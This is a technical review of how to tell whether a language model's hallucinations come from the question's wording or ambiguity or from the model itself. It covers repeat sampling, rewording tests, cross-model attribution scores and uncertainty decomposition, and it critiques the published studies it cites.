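Two biographies of the same person may cover different events, so comparing whole answers doesn't work well. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) check one sentence at a time. They generate a main answer and 20 further answers to the same prompt, then ask a language model whether each of the 20 supports a given sentence from the main answer. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. A sentence with no support from the other answers scores 1 and is probably invented.

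Manakul and colleagues tried this on 238 biographical passages written by GPT-3, in which human annotators had found that 73% of the 1,908 sentences contained an inaccuracy. The method's scores for whole passages had a correlation of 0.78 with the human scores (1 would be perfect agreement). With only four further answers the correlation was 0.76, so most of the benefit came from the first few repeats. It rose to 0.86 when the sentences were instead compared with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, so repetition works without a source, but checking against a source is better when one is available.

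### Newer tests of these methods

Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT have looked weaker in recent comparisons. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detection methods on 17 datasets with four open models, using five repeats for each question. On question answering, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.59–0.66, depending on the model, and two versions of SelfCheckGPT had 0.60–0.74. Perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of a single answer, beat semantic entropy with all four models and needed no repeats. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for its imitations of SelfCheckGPT. Its developers had a reason to choose a benchmark on which older methods do badly, since they were presenting a competing one, but the results in *OpenHalDet* are broadly similar.

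These figures are hard to compare with the original 0.790, because the models, questions and number of repeats all differ. Semantic entropy also has a known weakness: it misses errors that a model repeats every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that five wrong answers with the same meaning have a semantic entropy of zero, the same score as five matching right answers.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats when asked the same question again. They took wrong answers that a model had given at temperature zero and sampled 15 more answers to each question at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy detected the other errors with an AUROC of 0.82–0.92, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was only 0.36–0.54, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

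This failure follows almost directly from the definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the answers agreed. Their more important finding is that, on a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this pattern has continued in newer models, repeat sampling will catch a shrinking share of their errors. Asking a second model may help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

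### What scattered and repeated answers reveal about the cause

Scattered answers show that a model is uncertain, but not why. The question may be clear and the model may lack the fact, as with DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. The question may also be ambiguous, so the model assumes the 1967 film in some runs and the 2016 film in others. Or the question may have several right answers, as in an example from *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." If a model names the Royalists five times and the Parliamentarians five times, the semantic entropy is 0.69, although every answer is correct.

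The groups are more useful than the score for finding the cause. In the example with groups of six, three and one, nine of the ten answers are right for one film or the other, which suggests that the missing year caused most of the scatter. If the answers had named ten different actors who never voiced the snake, that would point to a gap in the model's knowledge. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that uncertainty scores also predict errors better when an automatic detector has a signal of whether the question is ambiguous.

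However, ambiguous questions often produce no scatter in the answers. *Why Don't You Know?* presents 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one that nobody could answer because it lacked a key detail. It tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models. Questions with several right answers raised the uncertainty scores, as expected. But when a key detail was missing, the models usually settled on one interpretation, so their answers looked more certain than their wrong answers to clear questions. Low semantic entropy is therefore poor evidence that a question was clear.

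A wrong answer that keeps coming back rules out bad luck. If a model had only a 10% chance of giving a particular wrong answer, the chance of it giving that answer five times in a row would be 1 in 100,000. But the model may not make the error every time. A model that gives the wrong answer 74% of the time still has about a 5% chance of giving it ten times in a row.

An error that repeats may still come from the question. The model may have learned a falsehood, but it may also fill in a detail missing from the question the same way every time. For example, if a user asks who voiced Kaa in *The Jungle Book* and means the 1967 film, a model that always assumes the 2016 film will answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time.

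## Does the error survive a change of wording?

Repeat sampling keeps the question fixed, so it can't show whether the model would have done better with different words. The rewording test changes the words and keeps the meaning. It has four steps:

1. Write several versions of the question that mean the same thing.
2. Check the meaning of each version and discard any that differ.
3. Ask each version several times, always in a new conversation.
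4. Compare how much the answers vary between versions with how much they vary within a single version.

### Writing and checking the versions

A rewording of an ambiguous question has to keep all of its readings. A good check is whether both versions have the same correct answers. "Which actor provided the snake's voice in The Jungle Book?" is a fair rewording of the snake question, but "Who voiced the snake in the first Disney film of The Jungle Book?" is not, because it specifies which film the user means. If the error went away with the second wording, the added detail could be the reason, and measuring the effect of added details is a separate test.

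The rest of the prompt has to stay the same too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the reasoning level and the scoring method as things to keep fixed. For multiple-choice questions, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also keeps the answer options in their original order, so that only the phrasing changes.

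In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe one of the more careful procedures for rewording questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini write each version using a hint such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a polite tone", and discarded versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining version asked for the same information, and a second model checked that the version and the original implied each other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions, and their judgments matched the automatic ones in 92–98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

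A model's rewordings of a question may be easier to answer than what users type. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in several ways. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points under the most harmful type of word-level change (typos are one type), but by only 0.4 points under the most harmful type of paraphrase. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the losses were 9.3 and 5.7 points. The researchers suggest that a model's paraphrase may standardise the language and so simplify the question. If the user's question had typos, some of the test versions should have them too.

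### Separating wording from chance

Suppose a tester writes five versions of a question and asks each one ten times, scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. If the model gets a version right with frequency p, the variance of its scores on that version is p(1 − p). The variance of all 50 scores then splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within versions + variance between the versions' averages

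*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same rule to whole benchmarks, where it separates differences between questions from differences between repeated answers. Three invented results show what it does for a single question:

| Case | Right answers out of ten, by version | Variance within | Variance between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wording | 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
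| Persistent error | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, every version has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the averages are all equal. In the second, every version has a variance of 0, but the averages are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.6, so the variance between them is (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 5 = 0.24.

In the third case, all 50 scores are the same, so there is no variance to split, and the share due to wording would be zero divided by zero. A model that was right all 50 times would also show no variance, so the tester has to report the average score as well. Reading the answers also helps, because 50 zeros could be the same wrong name 50 times, which is a persistent error, or many different wrong names, which looks more like guessing.

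In practice, a model that is right half the time under every version won't get exactly five out of ten each time. With five versions and ten runs of each, chance alone produces a between-version variance of about 0.02 on average, so a value that small isn't evidence that the wording matters.

With only one run of each version, the model in the first case could easily get three versions right and two wrong. The variance would be 0 within versions and 0.24 between them, as in the second case. Romanou and colleagues attribute around half of the variance in most open models, and more than a quarter in commercial ones, to wording. They ran each version once and acknowledge that these figures are therefore upper limits. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) estimates how much differences between runs can matter. When models answered the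 same creative prompt repeatedly, these differences made up 11% of the total variance in the originality of their ideas and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas.

Many researchers instead set the temperature to zero, where repeated answers should be nearly identical. This removes most chance variation, but it can exaggerate the effect of wording. If the right answer has a probability of 0.52 under one wording and 0.48 under another, with a single wrong answer taking the rest, the model will be right every time with the first wording and wrong every time with the second. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy would be almost the same with both.

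### Stable accuracy, changing answers

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) examined how changing the prompt affects the answers to individual questions. Benchmark developers had often found that accuracy barely changed between prompts and concluded that the prompt didn't matter much. The study tested 16 open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, with 10 to 50 variations of each prompt. It took the option the model scored as most probable as the model's answer, so random sampling played no part.

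Two measures show how much a model's answers depend on the wording of a question. *Ambiguity* is the share of questions in a benchmark for which at least two variations of the prompt lead to different answers. The term here describes the model's answers, not whether a question has several readings. *Self-consistency* is the probability, for a single question, that two randomly chosen variations lead to the same answer. If nine variations out of ten produce one answer and the tenth produces another, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

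Ganesh and colleagues set a threshold of 0.8. They call questions at or above it "prompt-agnostic", and the model gets these either consistently right or consistently wrong. They call everything below it "randomness", even if the model answered correctly with the benchmark's standard prompt. Using 0.7 or 0.9 instead moved some questions between categories but didn't change the main findings.

Llama2-13B-Chat averaged 34.8% accuracy on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points across 20 variations. Yet it changed its answer at least once on 60.5% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, 34.6%, but changed its answer on only 31.0%. Much more of Llama3's error therefore persisted across the variations, a difference that can't be seen from accuracy alone.

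The 60.5% needs some care, because one deviating answer in 20 is enough for a question to count. On Med-HALT, the researchers also only shuffled the answer options, without rewording anything. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, they shuffled the example questions placed before the real one. Wiki-FACTOR was the only benchmark in their main experiments with paraphrases, and Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer for 47.1% of the questions there.

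Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent. For example, Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. The popular version of the story probably dominates the training text. On Med-HALT, answers changed more often, especially numerical ones. The same model chose 1, 2, 3 or 4 as the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth, depending on the order of the options.

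Ganesh and colleagues also examined four scores for detecting hallucinations, three based on a model's probabilities and one on its internal representations. On each of three benchmarks, they tested whether each score's average differed between right and wrong answers across the 16 models, and between consistent and inconsistent answers. The difference was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 comparisons for consistency, but only six of the 12 for correctness. On TruthfulQA, none of the four scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

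The researchers' conclusion that detectors pick up consistency rather than correctness is a little too strong, because six significant results out of 12 suggest that the scores carry some information about correctness. The TruthfulQA result is still a good reason not to rely on such scores to detect persistent errors, and it agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that semantic entropy misses self-consistent errors.

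The study has three main limits. Choosing from a list is different from answering freely, and the order of a list can cause errors that don't arise with most users' questions. The models are old, and the newest is Llama 3. The researchers also didn't check that the paraphrases for Wiki-FACTOR kept their meaning, so some of the changed answers there may have been correct responses to a changed question.

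Faghih and colleagues avoid most of these problems. They used checked paraphrases and free-form answers to test 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, and found much the same pattern. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of a sample of SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording and 37.4% on average across all wordings. But its result changed with the wording on 29.7% of the questions, and on 13.9% the original wording gave a different result from the most common result across all wordings.

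The researchers counted declining to answer as a third result, alongside right and wrong, so some of these changes involve declining. Qwen3-1.7B changed its result on 47.2% of the SimpleQA questions, even though it was right only about 1% of the time. Nearly all of its changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer, so for a model that is so rarely right, the wording mostly affects whether it guesses.

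Stricter checks on meaning also reduced the measured effect of wording. Faghih and colleagues repeated their analysis of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using only the paraphrases that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 accepted. The share of problems on which the original wording gave an unusual result fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. It hardly changed for weaker models such as Llama 3 8B (13.7% to 13.1%). The researchers emphasise that their conclusions held up, but the stricter checks removed a third to a half of the apparent sensitivity to wording in the stronger models, where genuine failures are rare and faulty paraphrases therefore matter most.

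### Rewording can change the documents

If the model can search for documents, a new wording may bring back different ones, and the test then covers the search program as well as the model. Ganesh and colleagues measured this on Wiki-FACTOR and on FEVER, a collection of statements to verify. They used ten paraphrases of each prompt and gave the models Wikipedia passages found with BM25, a search method that matches words.

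Retrieval increased the number of consistently right answers and turned many persistent errors into unstable ones. On Wiki-FACTOR, paraphrasing changed the retrieved documents for 69–75% of the questions with unstable answers, depending on the model, but for only 24–29% of those with consistently right answers. The gap was much smaller on FEVER, because the documents changed for at least 80% of the questions in every category.

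In one case, Llama3-8B-Instruct had to continue a passage about the bar owner Tony Tarracino. Without retrieved documents, it usually chose the false statement that he retired in 1992. With retrieval, some paraphrases brought up a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model chose the correct statement. Other paraphrases missed that document, and the error remained. The model was right more often with retrieval, but its self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

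To test the model alone, a tester can retrieve documents once and supply them with every version of the question. Search methods that compare meanings may be less sensitive to wording than BM25, but Ganesh and colleagues didn't test any.

### Adding a second model

An earlier method combined rewording with a second model. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 could give the same false answer every time they asked a question, then answer correctly when they reworded it. When they asked "Is 3691 a prime number?", it kept saying no, usually claiming that the number was divisible by 7 and 13, but it correctly said yes to "Is the number 3691 prime?"

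SAC3 scores an answer in three stages:

1. The model writes ten rewordings of the question. It then checks whether each one means the same as the original, and the program discards those that don't.
2. The model answers each rewording, and a second model answers the original and the rewordings.
3. The first model compares each new question and answer with the original question and answer. A pair with the same meaning counts as 0 and a pair with a different meaning as 1.

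The score is the average, and a high score suggests that the original answer was wrong. The comparison includes the questions because "yes" and "no" can mean the same thing when the questions are worded differently. For example, "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "no" to "Does 3691 have any factors besides 1 and itself?"

Zhang, Li and colleagues compared this with repeating the original question ten times:

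| Questions | Repeats only (AUROC) | Rewordings (AUROC) | Rewordings and a second model (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 | not reported |
| US senators | 0.561 | 0.997 | not reported |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 | 0.870 |
| Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.772 | 0.772 |

The near-perfect scores on the first two sets are misleading. Every number in the first set was prime, so "yes" was always right, and the researchers wrote the wrong "no" answers themselves. In the second set, "no" was always right. A method could do well on either set by learning which of the two words GPT-3.5 tends to give to rewordings. The other two sets contain more varied questions and answers that people had checked. Rewording improved the AUROC on these sets by about 0.07. The second model, Guanaco-33B, helped on one of them but not the other.

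The gain on these two sets suggests that rewording exposes some errors that repetition misses. It doesn't show what caused them, because each rewording received only one answer. But if the second model repeatedly answers the original wording correctly, the question was at least clear enough to answer.

### Failing one version of an easy question

Much newer models still fail some versions of a question and pass others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks form 136 families of four similar versions, and each model attempted every version six times.

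The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly on all four tries. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on a single try and 63.0% on the stricter measure.

Accuracy inevitably falls somewhat when all 16 answers must be right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have meant getting all 16 right in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). The actual figure was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few versions that it nearly always failed. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from versions that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest came from versions that it failed in only some runs.

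Kelly and colleagues then looked at whether the models lacked an ability or failed only on particular versions of a task. A model that can't count overlapping objects should fail all four versions in a family of tasks that require it. But among the 12 best models, 61–85% of the families with any failure had exactly one version with failures. Different models also tended to fail the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on one version, which had 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three versions together had only 11 failures in 324 runs.

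This version had passed a manual review for ambiguity. Four people also answered the first version of every family without tools, and 90.8% of their answers were right. A reviewer attributed all 50 of their errors to carelessness or similar mistakes, not to unclear questions. All four people answered 86 of these questions correctly, yet at least one model failed at least once on 60 of the 86.

These tasks differ from a strict rewording test because the versions could change names, layouts or pictures, and they didn't always have the same answer. People tried only one version in each family, so the evidence that the others are clear comes from the review alone. The researchers also kept only versions that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for everyday questions. Misreading an image caused 73% of the wrong answers,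 and that has little to do with recalling facts.

### Was the original wording at fault?

If rewording a question fixes the error, the original wording was not necessarily faulty. Kelly and colleagues found that strong models fail easy questions that people understand without difficulty. Before the main experiment in *Spatial-IQ* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, its developers try their prompts on very easy cases, such as two stacked objects, and treat any failure there as a defect in the prompt. This is a sensible precaution when writing instructions, because they are easy to reword, but it is an unreliable way to find the source of an error. If the prompt was already clear, rewording it until the model succeeds hides a weakness in the model.

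The question "Is 3691 a prime number?" has one reading and one correct answer, so the error came from the model. This is a counterexample to Zhang, Li and colleagues, who call such errors "question-level" hallucinations and suggest that rewording may help by reducing ambiguity.

Faghih and colleagues found that when questions were carefully reworded, accuracy usually stayed about the same or fell slightly, with models losing some right answers and gaining others. Rewording should have raised accuracy on average if the original wordings were often faulty, so this result suggests that the originals were no worse than the alternatives.

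People look for better wordings only after a failure, so rewording seems more helpful than it is. In the second invented case, the model is always right under three wordings and always wrong under two. A user who starts with one of the two bad wordings will find that three of the four alternatives fix the error, and may conclude that the question was poorly written. A user who starts with one of the other three gets a right answer and never tries the alternatives.

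As with repeat sampling, what the answers say is better evidence of a faulty question, because each may be right for a different reading. Ganesh and colleagues noticed that answers on TruthfulQA were unstable mostly when the question might need clarification or had an unusual correct answer. For example, "What is the best medicine?" produced both "laughter" and the reply that it depends on the condition.

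An error that survives every rewording may still come from the question. Some Med-HALT questions refer to images that the dataset doesn't include. One describes a seven-year-old girl with a fever and a rash, and asks for a diagnosis that depends heavily on what the rash looks like. Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently gave the same wrong diagnosis, a more common illness that fits the written description. A faithful rewording couldn't have helped, because it would lack the same information.

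## Can scores compared across prompts and models assign the cause?

Rewording a question for one model can't show whether other models would make the same error. Giving several models the same questions under several types of prompt allows comparison across both prompts and models. In *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025) use scores based on these comparisons to decide whether hallucinations come from prompts or from models. They count fluent output as a hallucination if it is factually wrong, logically inconsistent or entirely fabricated.

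### How the scores work

Let Hᵢⱼ be the hallucination rate of model j under prompt type i. *Prompt Sensitivity* (PS) measures how far one model's rate moves, on average, when the prompt type changes:

PS = (1/n) Σᵢ |Hᵢⱼ − H̄ⱼ|

Here n is the number of prompt types and H̄ⱼ is the model's average rate across them. A model with rates of 20%, 30% and 40% under three prompt types has an average of 30%, so its PS is (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) / 3, or about 0.067. *Model Variability* (MV) applies the same calculation to one prompt type and m different models, with H̄ᵢ as their average rate:

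MV = (1/m) Σⱼ |Hᵢⱼ − H̄ᵢ|

A third score, the *Joint Attribution Score*, should reveal whether particular prompts and models make each other worse:

JAS = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ (Hᵢⱼ − H̄ⱼ)(Hᵢⱼ − H̄ᵢ) / (σ_P σ_M)

The two σ terms are the standard deviations of the rates across prompts and across models.

Anh-Hoang and colleagues use PS and MV to put each model into one of four categories. A score counts as high if it is above the median of the models tested.

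| | Low MV | High MV |
|---|---|---|
| High PS | Prompt-dominant | Mixed-origin |
| Low PS | Unclassified (noise) | Model-dominant |

They also define how clear a prompt is. A prompt gets one point for each of six things it does:

- gives the model a role, such as fact-checking assistant
- states the task and the output format
- sets units or numerical ranges
- sets a date or version
- says which sources the model may use
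- forbids speculation or tells the model what to do if unsure

Prompts with up to two points are "vague", and those with five or six are "specific".

### What the experiment found

The researchers tested five open models with five prompt types: a plain question, a question preceded by worked examples, a question with detailed instructions, a request to reason step by step, and a vague or misleading prompt. They tested each model on 100 examples from each of three datasets and repeated the runs with three random seeds at a temperature of 0.7.

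Vague prompts led to hallucinations in 38.3% of answers, compared with 18.1% for step-by-step prompts. The scores for each model were:

| Model | Hallucination rate | PS | MV | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 31.3% | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 28.4% | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed-origin |
| Gwen | 26.7% | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed-origin |
| Mistral 7B | 25.8% | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed-origin |
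| DeepSeek 67B | 23.2% | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant |

The medians are 0.079 for PS and 0.057 for MV. Mistral scores below both, so it is "unclassified" under the rules, but the researchers call it mixed. Gwen's scores equal the medians, and the rules don't cover that case.

The gap between 38.3% and 18.1% is hard to interpret because the prompts differ in more than clarity. The example of a vague prompt, "Can you tell me more about the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva?", has only one reasonable reading, and its flaw is that it suggests a false answer. The example of a step-by-step prompt ends with "The capital is Bern", which states the answer (unless that sentence is meant to be the model's reply).

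The checklist has a similar problem. "What is the capital of Switzerland?" scores at most two points, which classes it as vague, although it has only one reading and one correct answer. The matching specific prompt tells the model to reply "UNKNOWN" if unsure. A model could hallucinate less under that prompt because it declines more often, even if the question is no clearer.

### Do the labels identify a cause?

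PS and MV describe average rates, so they can't assign a cause to any single answer. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong under one prompt and a different 30 wrong under another. Its PS is zero, although every one of its errors depends on the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues found that prompts with similar average accuracy do often produce different answers to individual questions.

The labels also depend on which models the researchers chose. When five models are split at the median, two normally score above it and two below, even if all five are very sensitive to prompts. If the study had left out LLaMA 2 and OpenChat, Gwen would have had the highest PS of the remaining three, without any change in its answers.

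DeepSeek's low PS partly reflects its lower error rate. Its error rate varied by an average of 6.0 percentage points between prompt types, which is 26% of its overall rate, compared with 29–30% for the other four models. Relative to overall error rate, the "model-dominant" DeepSeek is almost as sensitive to prompts as the "prompt-dominant" LLaMA 2.

MV has a more basic problem, which is that its formula gives one number for each prompt type, but the results list one for each model. The researchers may have averaged each model's distance from the group average across the five prompt types. If so, the figures are odd. LLaMA 2 has the lowest MV, even though its overall rate is the furthest from the group average (4.2 points above it). DeepSeek's overall rate is 3.9 points below the average, so its MV could reach 0.080 only if it hallucinated more than the average model under at least one prompt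 type and much less under others. Its performance relative to other models would then depend on the prompt, which is a poor reason to call its errors model-dominant.

Even a correctly calculated distance from the average is weak evidence of fault, because it doesn't distinguish an unusually good model from an unusually bad one. DeepSeek received the label that attributes errors to the model, even though it had the lowest hallucination rate of the five models.

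### Errors that many models share

Anh-Hoang and colleagues suggest that if different models hallucinate consistently on the same prompt, the prompt is probably the cause. But models trained on similar text can pick up the same myths. In their tests, LLaMA 2 was asked how long swallowed chewing gum takes to digest and often gave the popular answer of seven years. Anh-Hoang and colleagues call this error prompt-induced, even though the question is clear and they report that DeepSeek answered it correctly. If every model had repeated the myth under every prompt, PS and MV would both be zero and the error would count as noise.

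The spatial task also contradicts the rule. Most of Kelly and colleagues' models failed the same version of it, even though that version had passed a review for ambiguity.

An error that several models share can come from both the question and the models. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil, such as using a software package that doesn't exist. Eleven of the requests fooled all 17 models. The requests were faulty, but the models also lacked knowledge of which packages exist. They fabricated code for 94% of the requests that named a fictional JavaScript package, but for only 14% of those that misspelled the name of a real package.

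In the same study, the request explained 34% of the variance in outcomes and the model 15%. The requests asked for different things, so these figures don't show that wording matters twice as much as the choice of model.

### How reliable are the published results?

Several results in the paper contradict each other:

- Its limitations section states that the researchers did not evaluate GPT-4, but a results table gives GPT-4 hallucination rates of 14.3%, 9.8% and 4.7% on the three datasets.
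- The same table gives LLaMA 2 a rate of 31.2% on TruthfulQA, while an earlier table has 27.8%.
- A caption describes prompt type as having only a weak effect on hallucination rates. Yet the gap between vague and step-by-step prompts is 20.2 points, compared with 8.1 points between the worst and best models.

The labels on individual examples are inconsistent too. The researchers attribute an error to the prompt if it disappears when the prompt is clearer or better structured. But they labelled DeepSeek's claim that Pluto is the largest planet a model error, even though it disappeared once the prompt included worked examples. They also list "Marie Curie discovered radioactivity with Pierre Curie" as a corrected answer, although Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity.

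The text even contains leftover drafting advice about how to impress a reviewer. With this many problems, the measured rates and labels are weak evidence about the five models, which were all old when it was published. Comparing prompts and models together is still useful, but it needs a better calculation.

### Separating prompt, model and interaction

A table with two prompts and two models is enough to show the better calculation. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, posed 142 factual questions to five open models in two forms, one complete and one without the main person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about the tribe of which Geronimo was a chief became "Of which tribe was this chief?" These are the error rates for two of the models, counting only the questions they tried to answer:

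| | Complete question | Detail missing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.7% | 60.0% | 18.3 points |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40.7% | 43.5% | 2.8 points |
| Gap between models | 1.0 point | 16.5 points | 15.5 points |

Three numbers summarise the table:

- **Prompt effect:** the average increase when the detail is missing, (18.3 + 2.8) / 2 = 10.6 points.
- **Model effect:** the average gap between the models, (1.0 + 16.5) / 2 = 8.8 points.
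- **Interaction:** the difference between the two increases, 18.3 − 2.8 = 15.5 points.

The interaction is the largest of the three effects, so the other two are misleading on their own. The missing detail raised Gemma's error rate by far more than 10.6 points and Nemotron's by far less. The models were almost equally accurate on complete questions and differed mainly on incomplete ones. MV follows the same pattern when calculated for each prompt, as its formula requires, with values of 0.005 for complete questions and 0.083 for incomplete ones. A high MV therefore doesn't mean that the errors are independent of the prompt.

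The joint score handles interactions badly. Each rate in a table can be written as

Hᵢⱼ = μ + pᵢ + mⱼ + gᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall average, pᵢ and mⱼ are the average effects of the prompt and the model, and gᵢⱼ is the interaction. The two brackets in the joint score then become (pᵢ + gᵢⱼ) and (mⱼ + gᵢⱼ). When they are multiplied and added up over the whole table, everything cancels except gᵢⱼ². The score is therefore the average squared interaction divided by σ_P σ_M, and it can never be negative. Anh-Hoang and colleagues take a positive score as a sign that prompts and models amplify each other's errors, but any interaction makes the score positive, including one where a model copes unusually well with a bad prompt.

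Chance could explain much of the interaction in the Gemma and Nemotron figures. These two models had the largest and smallest effects of the five, and each rate is based on roughly 90–140 answers. A rough calculation gives the interaction a standard error of about 9 points. Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the models never saw, so some errors on the "complete" questions also came from the questions.

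The result also depends on how a study counts requests for clarification. When a question was incomplete, Gemma asked for the missing detail or declined to answer 33.1% of the time, and Nemotron did so 35.2% of the time. They answered about 40% and 28% of all incomplete questions wrong, which is no higher than for complete questions. But across all five models, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 59.9% to 31.8% when the detail was missing. In the 469 cases where a model answered both forms of a question, 97 answers went from right to wrong and only 20 from wrong to right.

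Sadi and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for some questions being harder and some language models being weaker. For a given question and language model, they estimate that removing the detail multiplied the odds of an error by 4.12, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.76 to 6.14. But they didn't include an interaction between prompt and language model, so the estimate is a single average effect for all five language models.

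### Studies that fit the full model

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* includes the interaction and also separates it from chance. Its researchers gave 12 models ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle and ran each combination 100 times. They then fitted

score = overall average + model + prompt + interaction + variation between runs

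The choice of model explained 41% of the variance in the ideas' originality, the prompt 36%, their interaction 12%, and variation between runs the rest. For the number of ideas, the model explained 51% and the prompt only 4%. The effect of the same prompts can therefore depend heavily on the outcome measured, and neither result can be applied to factual errors.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) fits a similar model to factual questions from the MMLU benchmark. It estimates that differences between questions account for about 80% of the uncertainty in the average score, and that all the terms involving the prompt together account for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the instructions.

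These percentages depend heavily on which prompts the researcher includes. Messing excluded a fifth wording because it didn't tell models to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off as a result. Including it and marking those replies wrong would have raised the share due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. By contrast, *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a study of how often models invent authors for academic papers, reports that average hallucination rates changed little across three wordings of its prompt. A statement such as "prompts cause 30% of hallucinations" therefore means little without a description of the prompts.

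Small numbers of prompts and models also make the estimates very uncertain. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings from four prompts and three models. The estimated variance was 0.053 between prompts (confidence interval 0.016 to 0.996) and 0.077 between models (0.020 to 4.136). Anh-Hoang and colleagues used five prompts and five models, which is only slightly better. They propose a suitable statistical model with prompt, model and interaction effects, but report no estimates from it.

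To investigate a single error, a tester can build the same table for one question and fill each cell with repeated runs. With two wordings, two models and 25 runs per cell, the table takes 100 runs. In the earlier invented example, adding the year to the snake question cut a model's error rate from 60% to 8%. Suppose a second model has information only about the 2016 film and gets every run wrong with either wording. On average, adding the year would cut the error rate by 26 points, but it would cut the first model's rate by 52 points and leave the second's unchanged.

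## Did the question have more than one correct answer?

Adding the year to the snake question is a useful test only if the tester knows which film the user meant. Often the tester has only the question and some answers, and doesn't know whether the question had a second reading. *Why Don't You Know?* found that models usually settle on a single reading when a detail is missing, so repeating the question may not reveal another. Several methods therefore start by writing out the readings and having the model answer each one. They then estimate how much of the variation in the answers comes from the question and how much from the model.

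### Dividing the variation into two parts

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, introduced a calculation that many later methods build on. It has three steps:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification states that "this country" refers to the US.
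2. The model under test answers each clarified question several times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy.
3. The tester computes the entropy of all the answers together, and then the average entropy of the answers to each clarified question.

The two results fit into one equation:

H(Y) = I(Y; C) + H(Y | C)

Here Y is the answer and C is the clarification. H(Y) is the entropy of all the answers together, and H(Y | C) is the average entropy that remains after clarification. The difference, I(Y; C), is the information that the clarification gives about the answer. Hou and colleagues attribute this difference to the question and call it aleatoric uncertainty, the usual term for variation that a better model could not remove. They attribute the rest, H(Y | C), to the model and call it epistemic uncertainty, the usual term for variation that a better model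 could remove.

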